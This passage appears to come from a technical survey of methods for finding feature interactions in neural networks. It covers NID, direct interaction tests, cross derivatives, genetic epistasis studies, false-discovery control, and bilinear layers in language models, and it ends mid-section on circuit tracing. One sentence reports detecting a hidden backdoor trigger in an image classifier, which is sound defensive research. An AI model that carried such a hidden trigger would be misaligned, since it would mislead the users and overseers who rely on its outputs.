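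An input's effect on a hidden unit depends on its weight multiplied by how much the input varies. The usual remedy is therefore to divide each input by its standard deviation or range. It is best to do this before training, because a weight penalty is greater for larger weights. An input in kilometres needs weights 1,000 times larger than the same input in metres, so the penalty may suppress its effect.

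Using the same range for all inputs also makes interaction strengths comparable. Tsang and colleagues note that if both inputs range from −c to c instead of −1 to 1, the coefficient of x1x2 for a single unit shrinks in proportion to 1/c. The product x1x2 can reach c², so the interaction's effect on the unit grows in proportion to c.

For rare events, the right scale depends on the purpose. If 1 percent of people carry a genetic variant, recorded as 0 or 1, its standard deviation is about 0.1. The raw weight describes the variant's effect on a carrier. Multiplying that weight by the standard deviation makes it about ten times smaller and describes how much the variant contributes to differences across the population. A doctor may need the raw weight and a population geneticist the scaled one, and the two weights can rank the same interactions differently.

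### Correlated inputs

When two inputs carry nearly the same information, the data do not determine which one the network should use. Tsang and colleagues report that correlated inputs sometimes cause NID to miss interactions or report false ones, and that every detection method has this problem.

Suppose x3 is always equal to x1, and the outcome depends on ReLU(x1 + x2). Three units make the same predictions:

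| Unit | NID's highest-scoring sets | Sum of incoming weights | Sum of their squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 + x2) | {1,2}: 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(x3 + x2) | {2,3}: 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(0.5x1 + x2 + 0.5x3) | {1,2} or {2,3}: 0.5; {1,2,3}: 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

By the definition, {1,2,3} is an interaction of the third unit, although only two distinct quantities interact in the data. The L1 penalty is the same for all three units, but the L2 penalty is smallest for the third. With ten copies of x1, the L2 penalty would be smallest if the weight were split evenly, with 0.1 on each copy. The network would then contain an interaction of order eleven with a score of only 0.1. Correlated inputs can therefore make an interaction look higher in order and weaker than it is. This is a serious concern in genetics, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together.

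Correlation can also turn an interaction into main effects. The product of two inputs can be written as

x1x2 = ½x1² + ½x2² − ½(x1 − x2)².

If the inputs are nearly equal, the last term is small. For normally distributed inputs with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, replacing that term by its average leaves an error with a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 1.38 for x1x2 itself. A network can therefore predict the product almost perfectly from two parabolas, without any weights that indicate the interaction {1,2}. A network may also do the reverse and use x1x2 to represent the square of one input.

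One remedy is to combine closely correlated inputs into groups before training and look for interactions between the groups. Warrell and colleagues did this to some extent by using gene modules as inputs. The result is less specific, because the analyst learns that two groups interact but not which of their members are responsible.

### Paths that are never active together

NID's influence counts every path as active and every product as positive, so it can greatly exceed the size of a unit's gradient, and the ratio between them can double with every layer. Consider a network whose first hidden layer contains the two cancelling units, p = ReLU(x1 + x2) and n = ReLU(−x1 − x2). Each further layer computes ReLU(p − n) and ReLU(n − p), where p and n are now the two values from the layer below. The output subtracts the second value in the last layer from the first, so y = x1 + x2 at any depth.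 With D hidden layers, there are 2^D paths from x1 to y, each with an absolute product of 1, but only one is active at a time because one unit in every layer is off. With four hidden layers, the absolute sum for x1 is 16, while the slope is 1. NID gives {1,2} a score of 16, although the two inputs do not interact.

Summing the signed products does not help, because all 16 are positive. PID does better because it scores only the strongest path from each first-layer unit. It still reports the false pair, but the pair's score stays at 2 at any depth.

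Half of the weights between the hidden layers in this network are unnecessary. When n is positive, p is zero, so ReLU(p − n) is zero with or without the weight from n. The weight from p in the other unit is unnecessary for the same reason. A penalty would shrink these weights. Without them, only two paths from x1 remain, and the absolute sum falls from 16 to 2.

Large networks show a similar pattern. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, used the sum of absolute path products to calculate an upper limit on how much worse an 18-layer image classifier would do on new images than on its training images. The limit was about 30 orders of magnitude too high. Removing many of the network's weights lowered it by up to 13 orders of magnitude. This is indirect evidence about NID, because the calculation contains other approximations and does not measure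 slopes. Overestimating every first-layer unit by the same factor would not change NID's ranking, but the ranking becomes less accurate when some units have many more inactive or cancelling paths than others.

One way to reduce the excess is to replace NID's influence with the absolute gradient of the output with respect to each first-layer unit, averaged over the data. In the four-layer example, the gradient is 1 or −1 for both first-layer units, so the score for {1,2} falls from 16 to 2. The remaining 2 comes from the first layer, where NID adds the contributions of two units whose interactions cancel.

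## Checking traced interactions against the network's outputs and the data

A pair of inputs can have large weights without interacting in the output, either because two hidden units cancel or because a hidden unit never switches between active and inactive. To find such errors, the analyst runs the network, changing the inputs of a traced set together and separately, and checks whether the separate effects add up to the joint effect.

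If the effects of changing the inputs separately don't add up to the effect of changing them together, the network uses those inputs jointly. Showing that the real outcome also depends on them jointly requires a test on cases the network did not train on. The analyst usually needs an experiment to claim that changing the inputs would cause the joint effect.

### Changing the inputs together and separately

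For the pair {1,2}, choose reference values b1 and b2 and new values a1 and a2, and hold all other inputs fixed. The test calculates

D = f(a1, a2) − f(a1, b2) − f(b1, a2) + f(b1, b2).

D is the effect on f of changing both x1 and x2, minus the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. If f is the sum of a function that doesn't depend on x1 and a function that doesn't depend on x2, D is zero.

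In the example network, y = 0 when all inputs are zero. Setting x1 to 1 gives 3.20, setting x2 to −1 gives 0, and doing both gives 0.86, so D = 0.86 − 3.20 − 0 + 0 = −2.34. But at x1 = x2 = 1, the output is 5.62, which is the sum of the separate outputs, 3.20 and 2.42, so D is 0. The large weights into h1 show that x1 and x2 can interact, and computing D at different input values shows where they do.

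For a set I of k inputs, the test needs 2^k runs of the network:

D = Σ (−1)^(k − |S|) f(new values for the inputs in S, reference values for the rest of I),

where S runs over all subsets of I, including the empty set and I itself. For {1,2,3}, with a reference of zero and new values of 1, −1 and 1, the eight runs are:

| Inputs changed | y | Sign in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | − |
| x1 | 3.200 | + |
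| x2 | 0 | + |
| x3 | 0.996 | + |
| x1 and x2 | 0.860 | − |
| x1 and x3 | 4.196 | − |
| x2 and x3 | 0.800 | − |
| all three | 1.816 | + |

The sum is 0.156, so the triple is a weak interaction. For {1,2,4}, which is not an interaction, the sum is zero at every setting.

The set I is an interaction exactly when D is nonzero for some choice of new values and of the other inputs. If D is zero for every choice, the formula can be rearranged to write f as a sum of functions that each hold one member of I at its reference value. Each function therefore leaves out a member of I, so I is not an interaction. One nonzero D is enough to prove an interaction, but getting zero for a finite number of choices can't rule one out.

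When one input of a pair changes to 1 and the other to −1, the test on the example network gives −2.34 for {1,2}, −0.68 for {3,4}, −0.236 for {1,3}, −0.196 for {2,3}, and −0.08 for each of the other two pairs. Apart from the sign, these are exactly the scores from the pairwise variant of NID. For non-negative weights a and b,

ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a) − ReLU(−b) = −min(a, b),

so the smaller weight is the size of the interaction at this setting. The agreement depends on the example's zero biases and non-negative weights. In three networks from earlier sections, NID and the test disagree about {1,2}:

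| Function | NID score | Largest D |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2) | 2 | 0 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2 + 10), inputs from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "And" built in two layers, inputs from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |

Rescaling a hidden unit cannot affect the test either, because the test uses only the network's outputs.

D also depends on the settings chosen. If x1 and x2 range evenly from −1 to 1 and the reference is zero, D for {1,2} is exactly zero in half of all settings. It is therefore sensible to draw many settings from the data and average the absolute values of D, since positive and negative values could cancel. For 100 traced sets of four inputs and 1,000 settings each, this takes 1.6 million runs, which is quick for a small network. Testing every possible set would still be impossible with hundreds of inputs, so tracing remains useful for choosing candidates.

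When inputs are correlated, changing one alone can create a case that never occurs in the data, as happens if x1 and x3 are always equal. The network was not trained on such cases, so its output may be arbitrary. A nonzero D then describes the network's function but perhaps not any real case.

### Cross derivatives

An analyst can also measure an interaction at a single point with the cross derivative ∂²f/∂x1∂x2, which is the rate at which the slope with respect to x1 changes as x2 changes. For larger sets, the analyst differentiates with respect to each member in turn. Integrating the cross derivative over the rectangle between the reference and the new values of x1 and x2 gives D.

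A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so every cross derivative is zero within each piece. The interactions lie on the boundaries where units switch on or off, and the derivative does not exist there. In the example network, when x3 is zero, h1 switches on or off along the line 2x1 + 1.5x2 = 0. D is −2.34 for the rectangle from (0, 0) to (1, −1) because the line passes through it, and 0 for the rectangle from (0, 0) to (1, 1) because the line touches it only at a corner.

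Cross derivatives therefore require a smooth activation function. One option is softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, which approaches ReLU as β grows. If softplus replaces ReLU in h1, the cross derivative for x1 and x2 is:

| Setting (x3 = x4 = 0) | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0 | 1.17 | 11.7 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = −1 | 1.10 | 0.31 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Strong smoothing spreads the interaction to settings where the original network has none, while weak smoothing concentrates it in a narrow band that a small sample of points can miss.

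Integrated Hessians, a method by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, averages the cross derivative along a straight line from a reference case to the case of interest. With a reference of zero, the score for two different inputs is

x1x2 ∫∫ st f12(st·x) ds dt,

where f12 is the cross derivative and s and t both run from 0 to 1. For the function x1x2, this gives x1x2/4. Counting both orders of the inputs gives half the product, and the method assigns the other half to the inputs individually. Its scores are therefore not on the same scale as D.

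The score also depends on the reference case. In the example network, every straight line from zero meets the switching boundaries only at its starting point, unless it runs along one. So with zero as the reference case, the score for {1,2} at (1, −1) shrinks towards zero as the smoothing becomes weaker, although D is −2.34. A version called Expected Hessians reduces this dependence by averaging over many reference cases.

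### A comparison with NID

Lerman, Venuto and colleagues compared cross derivatives with NID in *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* (2021). Their method, T-NID, trains a network with GELU, another smooth alternative to ReLU. It averages the squared cross derivative over only four cases: the ones closest to the data's mean, minimum and most common values, and one chosen at random. They chose these four after testing many other combinations on separate artificial functions. To find larger sets, T-NID extends only the highest-scoring sets of the previous order.

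They used the ten artificial functions from NID's own benchmark. The table gives the AUC for pairs:

| Method | Average | F4 | F6 | F7 | F9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NID, plain network | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| NID, with separate networks for main effects | 0.92 | 0.996 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| GLIDER, cross derivatives with softplus | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| T-NID, cross derivatives with GELU | 0.975 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

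T-NID's lead over NID comes entirely from F2, F4, F7 and F9. On the other six functions, NID is slightly ahead on average. Using cross derivatives does not guarantee a better score than NID, since GLIDER also uses them and scored lower.

The two methods were also run on different networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using derivatives instead of weights. NID's networks used ReLU and a penalty that keeps the weights sparse, while T-NID's used GELU and no such penalty. In the PID experiments on the same functions, changing the network alone moved NID's average by about 0.03. Gao and Sun's comparison is fairer because it applied both methods to the same networks, and there too second derivatives found more of the true pairs. Together, the two studies are good evidence that derivatives rank pairs better than weights do, though the size of the advantage is uncertain.

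For larger sets, Lerman and colleagues compared the methods one order at a time:

| Order | NID | T-NID |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The list of true interactions contained only those that at least one of the two methods had found, so the scores only compare the methods with each other. NID's score of 0.08 is far below the 0.5 of a random ranking, probably because true triples missing from NID's list counted as ranked last. Each hidden unit contributes only one triple to that list, and Lerman and colleagues report that NID missed nearly all the true ones. The result confirms that NID is weak on triples but probably exaggerates the weakness. At orders four and five, the differences between the methods are within the variation between trials.

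Lerman and colleagues suggest that classifiers can keep ReLU, because the softmax that produces the probabilities is already smooth. The softmax makes the cross derivatives nonzero, but the results can be misleading. Within one linear piece of a two-class ReLU network, the cross derivative of the probability is proportional to the product of the two inputs' slopes, so any two inputs with main effects appear to interact.

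### Simulated genes

Van Hilten and colleagues tested NID on GenNet networks, whose connections follow known genes, so NID compares only variants that connect to the same gene unit. They compared it with two other interpretation methods, Deep Feature Interaction Maps (DFIM) and PathExplain. DFIM changes one variant and measures how much the importance scores of the others change, which is close to the direct test above. PathExplain uses Expected Hessians. Both methods started from the hundred most important variants to limit computation, while NID was fast enough to search all the variants.

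Three methods that use no neural network served as baselines. LightGBM builds an ensemble of decision trees and uses them to score pairs. MB-MDR tests every pair statistically, without assuming a particular form of interaction. Epiblaster filters all pairs by how much their correlation differs between patients and controls, then runs a regression on the best ones.

The first simulations came from GAMETES, a program that generates pairs of variants that affect a disease only in combination. The data sets had 25 to 1,000 variants and 3,000 or 12,000 people. Van Hilten and colleagues measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve. With a single true pair, this is roughly one divided by the pair's rank, so it is 1 for first place and 0.5 for second. They analyzed only the 142 of 280 simulations in which both versions of the network predicted better than chance:

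| Method | All 142 simulations | Networks with a prediction AUC of at least 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| DFIM | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| PathExplain | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| NID | 0.63 | 0.89 |

When the network had learned the pair well, all three methods usually found it. Most failures therefore came from training the network rather than from interpreting it. Epiblaster averaged 0.80, and MB-MDR beat the network methods in most simulations. Networks predicted much worse when the two variants belonged to different genes, because the network's connections gave the variants little opportunity to combine.

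The second set of simulations came from EpiGEN, which imitates real human genotypes. In 288 of its 384 simulations, some variants also had individual effects. NID was the best of the three network methods in most of these simulations, so its last place on GAMETES does not generalize to more realistic data. LightGBM did best overall.

Results depended heavily on the form of the interaction. All methods did poorly on joint-recessive pairs, where the effect requires two copies of both variants. MB-MDR did best on these pairs, but averaged only 0.39. If 30 percent of the copies of each gene carry the variant, only 0.8 percent of people have two copies of both, so there are few examples to learn from. A joint-dominant effect requires only one copy of each variant, and 26 percent of people have at least that. MB-MDR and Epiblaster could not detect multiplicative pairs, but the networks predicted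 best on these.

Main effects also weakened the link between prediction and detection, because a network could reach a high AUC by learning the effects of single variants without learning the pair.

### Candidate pairs for bowel disease

For inflammatory bowel disease, van Hilten and colleagues trained their networks on 65 percent of the 66,280 people, using 38,825 variants. The better network had an AUC of 0.793 on the test data. They took the top 100 pairs from each of seven rankings: NID, DFIM and PathExplain on two versions of the network, plus LightGBM. They then tested each pair with a logistic regression:

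log-odds of disease = β0 + β1v1 + β2v2 + γv1v2 + seven terms for genetic ancestry,

where v1 and v2 are the numbers of copies of each variant. A nonzero γ means that the two effects do not add up on the log-odds scale.

The regression used the remaining 35 percent of people, about 23,200. Testing on the training data would have favoured the pairs that the network had picked up there. Using separate data also means that the significance threshold needs to account for only about 700 tests instead of all 754 million possible pairs, so it is about 0.00007 instead of 0.00000000007. The separation is not complete, since part of the 35 percent also guided the choice of training settings.

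Seven pairs passed, and the supplementary tables of van Hilten and colleagues show where they came from:

| Nearest genes | Distance in DNA letters | Found by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTNL2 and NOTCH4 | 154,000 | LightGBM | 4.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| LINC01475 (both) | 4,500 | LightGBM | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| LINC01475 (both) | 1,600 | LightGBM | 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| NOD2 and NKD1 | 85,000 | NID | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| NOD2 (both) | 18,000 | PathExplain, LightGBM | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
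| NKD1 and NOD2 | 54,000 | NID | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| NOD2 and SP3 | different chromosomes | PathExplain | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

NID contributed two of the seven, but its top pair, two well-known variants in NOD2, was not among them. DFIM contributed none. None of the seven would have passed the threshold for an exhaustive search, which supports choosing candidates first, as long as the choice uses separate data.

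In six of the seven pairs, the two variants lie close together on one chromosome, which suggests another explanation. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so two measured variants can jointly indicate an unmeasured third. If this third variant raises the risk on its own and occurs mainly on stretches of DNA that carry both measured ones, the product v1v2 predicts the disease better than v1 and v2 separately, even though the measured variants do not interact. The regression cannot distinguish this from a true interaction.

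Van Hilten and colleagues also emphasize the agreement between methods, which they measured by comparing lists of single variants rather than pairs. Most of these variants already had known links to the disease. On one version of the network, the same variant appeared in all of PathExplain's top 100 pairs, and another appeared in 99 of DFIM's top 100, so such lists may mainly reflect strong main effects.

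By contrast, ten of NID's top 20 pairs on the same version of the network combine just five variants. The strongest two score 0.00734 together. The third scores 0.00704 with each of them, the fourth 0.00671 with each of the first three, and the fifth 0.00646 with each of the first four. Taking the minimum weight at a single hidden unit produces this pattern, because a variant has the same score with every variant that has a larger weight. The five variants lie on four different chromosomes, although each unit is supposed to represent one gene.

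This pattern undermines an attempt to find three-way interactions. Van Hilten and colleagues looked for triangles, sets of three variants whose three pairs all appeared in a method's top 100, and suggest that such variants probably form a three-way interaction. They found 81 triangles with NID on one network and 71 on the other, but only 18 with LightGBM and 2 with PathExplain. Any three variants with large weights into one unit create a triangle under NID, so most of the difference probably comes from the scoring rule. Nor would a triangle establish a three-way interaction, because all three pairs can interact without one. A proper check would add v1v2v3 to a regression that already contains the three pairs, or calculate the alternating sum over the eight settings of the three variants.

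### What counts as an interaction in the data

Statistical tests can disagree because they measure interaction on different scales. Suppose the log-odds of a disease are 0 without either of two risk factors, 1 with one of them and 2 with both. The effects add on the log-odds scale, so γ is zero. But the probabilities are 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88, which gives D = 0.88 − 2 × 0.73 + 0.50 = −0.08. The direct test will therefore find an interaction in a classifier's probabilities but not in its log-odds, so the network and the data need to be tested on the same scale.

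The disagreement can be large. The database *EpiSNPdb* lists 202,032 candidate pairs for 16 types of cancer, but only 7,762 passed all three of its statistical tests. *EpiSNPdb* attributes the small overlap to the different aspects of epistasis that the tests capture. That is plausible, but false positives could also produce a small overlap.

### EpiDetect and blood pressure

*A novel explainable deep-learning approach for network analysis of epistatic interactions* (Mastropietro, Markopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents EpiDetect, which searches for interacting variants that affect blood pressure. Its core algorithm, EpiCID, uses only the network's weights. *Toward Explainable Biomedical Deep Learning* (Mastropietro, 2024) gives EpiCID's formulas, which reuse two components of NID.

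1. Describe each input i by a list with one number per first-layer unit: the absolute weight from i to the unit, multiplied by the unit's influence on the output.
2. For two inputs, calculate the cosine between their lists. It is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if the inputs use entirely separate units.
3. At each first-layer unit, take the smaller of the two inputs' absolute weights, and add these up over all units.
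4. Multiply the sum by the cosine.

In the example network, this gives:

| Pair | Sum of smaller weights | Cosine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| {3,4} | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| {1,3} | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.043 |
| {2,3} | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.039 |
| {2,4} | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| {1,4} | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The ranking agrees with that of pairwise NID, but step 3 leaves out the unit's influence, so rescaling can change the ranking. After the tenfold rescaling of h2 from the previous section, the score of {3,4} rises to 6.6 and exceeds that of {1,2}. Like the weight correlations of Liu, Duan and colleagues, EpiCID can give a high score to two inputs whose effects are only additive.

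Mastropietro applied the method to data from 456,057 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Depending on the blood pressure measure, the inputs were 264 to 342 genetic variants that earlier studies had linked to blood pressure. Using only these variants keeps the search small but excludes variants that affect blood pressure only in combination with others.

There were no known interactions to check against, so the evaluation was indirect. One test used three databases to find the traits associated with the genes that appeared in the most pairs. Blood pressure ranked first more consistently for EpiCID than for NID and two statistical methods. But every input came from a study of blood pressure, so almost any selection of these genes should do well. EpiCID and NID differed in only one of the nine comparisons, where the correct trait ranked first for EpiCID and third for NID.

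Another test measured whether a few variants dominated the list, which might indicate that their main effects had produced false pairs. Among the top 1,000 pairs for systolic pressure, the five most frequent variants appeared 466 times with EpiCID, 575 with NID, and 782 and 972 with the two statistical methods, BOOST and MDR. A low count is weak evidence, however, because a random list of 1,000 pairs would have an even lower one, with fewer than 100 appearances for its top five. The direct test on the trained network would have been more informative, and with at most 342 variants, it could have covered every pair.

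Work on sets larger than pairs has the same difficulty. GENIE, a 2026 framework, uses deep networks to rank high-order combinations of variants and genes in Alzheimer's disease. Its developers support the results with existing literature and statistical checks, and describe it as a tool for generating hypotheses.

### Controlling false discoveries

A ranking does not show how many of its top sets are false. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (2024) points out that deep networks provide no meaningful p-values for interactions, so the usual corrections for multiple tests, which need p-values, cannot be used. The paper aims instead to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false sets among those reported.

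One approach adds knockoffs to the network's inputs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of an input that has the same correlations with the other inputs as the original but carries no extra information about the outcome. The network trains on the originals and knockoffs together, and the analyst scores all the pairs. *DeepROCK* (2023) applies this idea to deep networks.

Each pair of inputs has four versions: one with both originals, two with one original and one knockoff, and one with both knockoffs. If neither input has an effect, all four are equally likely to score above a given threshold. If only one has an effect, the original pair is as likely to score above the threshold as the mixed pair that replaces the other input with its knockoff. In both cases, the expected number of false original pairs equals the number of mixed pairs minus the number of pairs with two knockoffs. If 100 original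 pairs, 12 mixed pairs and 2 knockoff pairs score above the threshold, about 10 of the 100 are false. The analyst can raise or lower the threshold until the estimated share of false pairs is acceptable.

The estimated number of false pairs is too low when both inputs in a pair have main effects but do not interact. Their large weights can give the original pair a high score, but their knockoffs have no main effects and rarely score as high. Diamond, the method in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, addresses this by removing the main effects from each score before applying the threshold. It also removes biases unrelated to the outcome. Diamond can use interaction scores from existing methods, so in principle it could also calibrate weight-based scores.

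Shuffling is a simpler way to make artificial inputs. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* creates decoy variants by reordering people's genotypes in blocks, which keeps each variant's frequency and its correlation with neighbouring decoys but breaks the link with the outcome. The benchmark covers only single variants, but the same decoys could provide false pairs. Real variants outscore decoys more easily than knockoffs because decoys are not correlated with the real variants. For example, a harmless variant next to a harmful one predicts the disease and so outscores its decoy, whereas its knockoff would also be partly correlated with the disease.

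### From prediction to cause

Even an interaction that holds in new data may not be causal. Suppose doctors give two drugs together only to the sickest patients. A network trained on hospital records could learn that the combination predicts death far more strongly than either drug alone. The direct test would confirm that the network uses the pair, and a regression on new records from the same hospitals would confirm the pattern, but the combination might still be harmless or even save lives.

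Genetic data avoid part of this problem because a disease cannot change the variants a person inherits. But an unmeasured neighbouring variant or a difference in ancestry can still create a false interaction. The seven ancestry terms in the bowel disease regression address only the ancestry problem.

A factorial experiment is a direct way to establish a causal interaction between two changes. It compares four groups, which receive neither change, only the first, only the second, or both. For the two drugs, a trial would randomly assign patients to the groups. For two variants, a laboratory could edit cells to carry neither, just one, or both. The calculation is the same as for the network, with each group's average outcome in place of f. Testing a traced triple for a causal interaction would need eight groups.

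## Reading interactions from the weights of language models

Testing a set of inputs requires each input to mean something, as a gene or a drug does. The numbers that enter a layer of a language model have no such meanings. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Most language models are transformers, which update these lists in two kinds of layer. An attention layer copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. An MLP layer is a small feedforward network that works on one token's list at a time. The model adds each layer's output to each token's list, then turns the last token's final list into a score for every possible next token.

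A largest-weight trace through an MLP layer would therefore return positions in a list, such as {17, 204}, which have no clear meaning by themselves. Every path from a token to the output through an attention layer also includes a factor that changes with the text, because attention calculates how much each token takes from each earlier one.

Single hidden units are hard to interpret too, because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it represents each concept by a direction in the space of the units' values and lets the directions overlap. For example, two units can hold five concepts if their directions are 72 degrees apart in a plane. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) observed in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that small networks learn this arrangement. Each unit then carries parts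 of several concepts, so a large weight into it has no single meaning. Reading one concept from the two units also picks up 0.31 times each neighbouring concept and −0.81 times each of the other two. If only one concept is present at a time, a ReLU with a bias of −0.31 removes these errors.

Researchers have tried to read interactions from the weights of language models in three ways. Some replace the usual hidden units with bilinear layers, which give exact pairwise interactions. Others look for weights between concepts, which give single connections and paths. Others train models with few weights, which give larger groups, but a person still has to work out which members interact. Unlike NID and PID, these approaches do not produce a ranked list of high-order interactions.

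### Layers that multiply

In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit calculates two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them:

h_a = (Σ_i w_ai x_i)(Σ_j v_aj x_j) = Σ_i Σ_j w_ai v_aj x_i x_j.

If the output adds up these units with weights u_a, it equals

y = Σ_i Σ_j q_ij x_i x_j, where q_ij = Σ_a u_a w_ai v_aj.

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) calls the table of the q_ij an interaction matrix. For two different inputs, the product x_i x_j appears twice in the sum, once with q_ij and once with q_ji. Only q_ij + q_ji affects y, so the paper replaces both numbers with their average. The two inputs then interact exactly when the coefficient of their product, 2q_ij, is not zero.

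The example network becomes bilinear if each first-layer unit squares its sum instead of applying a ReLU. In reduced form, it is then

y = 1.56(2x1 + 1.5x2 + 0.1x3)² + 0.8(0.1x1 + x3 + 0.8x4)² + 0.4(0.2x2 + 0.1x3 + 1.2x4)².

| Pair | Coefficient in the bilinear version | Pairwise NID score in the original |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 9.36 | 2.34 |
| {3,4} | 1.38 | 0.68 |
| {1,3} | 0.78 | 0.236 |
| {2,3} | 0.48 | 0.196 |
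| {2,4} | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| {1,4} | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The order is almost the same, but the coefficients are exact properties of the function. Units that cancel each other also cancel in q_ij, and rescaling a unit leaves q_ij unchanged. However, the three triples of the original network are lost, because a sum of products of two inputs contains no three-way interaction.

A layer with 512 inputs has 130,816 pairs, so Pearce and colleagues summarise the matrix by its eigenvectors. These are directions v_k at right angles to one another, each with a number λ_k, its eigenvalue, such that

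y = Σ_k λ_k (v_k · x)².

Here v_k · x is the sum of the inputs weighted by the entries of v_k. Dropping the terms with the smallest eigenvalues leaves a short approximation. In the bilinear example, the largest eigenvalue is 9.8, and its eigenvector consists almost entirely of x1 and x2. The next is 1.6, and its eigenvector consists mainly of x3 and x4. Because (v_k · x)² contains only products of two inputs, an eigenvector with fifty large entries does not represent an interaction of order fifty.

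A single product needs two eigenvectors, one with a positive eigenvalue and one with a negative:

x1x2 = ¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)².

Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a six-layer transformer trained on simple stories. To deal with superposition, they first trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a layer's values as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a learned feature, and many match a concept a person can name. The researchers then expressed the interaction matrix in terms of these features instead of list positions.

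One output feature responds to negations such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. Its largest coefficients pair features for negations with features that favour negative words, and neither kind has much effect without the other. Two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, stand out from the rest. The two terms for these eigenvalues alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activity, and 0.76 in cases where the feature was active.

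Pearce and colleagues chose this example by hand, but they also tested many features in three models with up to 16 layers. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active. Although the coefficients are exact, the result depends on the dictionary of features used to interpret them, which is approximate. In one test on the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's error hardly changed.

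The eigenvectors are fairly stable between training runs, at least in small image classifiers. In networks trained separately on handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

### Stacking bilinear layers

A second bilinear layer multiplies products from the first, so it can form terms such as (x1x2)(x3x4). Each further layer doubles the degree, so L layers reach degree 2^L. If all the inputs in such a term are different, it is an interaction of order 2^L. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) adds a constant input of 1, which lets the network also form terms of lower degree.

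Every coefficient is still exact, but there are too many to write down. With 512 inputs and a constant, three layers give a table of 513^8 entries, about 5 × 10^21, and more than 10^17 remain after merging duplicates.

Dooms and colleagues avoid the table by searching for the most important directions at each layer. In a three-layer classifier for photographs of house numbers, they could remove about 70 percent of the dimensions without losing accuracy. Multiplication by the constant made up about 90 percent of the interaction matrices' size in the first two layers, so those layers mostly added their inputs. Most of the multiplication between inputs happened in the last layer. The network could have used interactions of order eight, but it seems to have relied mainly on products of two directions. Its accuracy was 85.4 percent, compared with 87.3 percent for a ReLU network. Dooms and colleagues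 expect deeper models to be harder to interpret.

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) extend the method to attention, using layers that multiply two attention scores instead of applying the usual nonlinear function. Each score is a product of information from two tokens, and the layer multiplies both scores by the information it copies, so the degree is five. Their algorithm measures how similar two such models are by working through the weights layer by layer, without writing out the full table. In an image classifier, it detected a hidden trigger that made the network classify any image with a small black diamond as a "9", even though the comparison used no images with the diamond. They also used the algorithm to track the training of a two-layer language model. High-order terms count towards the similarity score, but the algorithm does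 not list them. They say their experiments give stronger evidence that it can detect changes than that it can attribute them to particular components.

Other researchers put the products into the dictionary instead of the model. The features in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) are polynomials whose geometry can be read from the autoencoder's weights. *PolySAE* (2026) adds explicit terms for combinations of learned features, including triples. This is a form of high-order detection, but the terms describe how features combine in a model's activations without showing which of the model's weights produce the combination.

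Bilinear layers perform nearly as well as common nonlinear ones in the small models tested so far. Pearce and colleagues needed about 6 percent more training data to match the loss (the prediction error that training minimises) of SwiGLU, a common type of layer that passes one of the two sums through a nonlinear function. With equal training time, the difference disappeared. They also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually removing the nonlinear function during further training, which left its loss about 0.05 higher. But *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes that bilinear layers perform worse in some settings, and proposes a replacement meant to keep the weights readable. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), deployed models still use nonlinear gates, and no exact table of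 coefficients exists for them.

### Weights between learned features

Researchers at Anthropic work with ordinary transformers and look for weights between learned features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder had up to 30 million learned features. Each feature reads from a token's list along one direction and writes to the list along others. The weight from feature s to a later feature t is

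V_st = (the sum of s's writing directions in the layers before t) · (t's reading direction).

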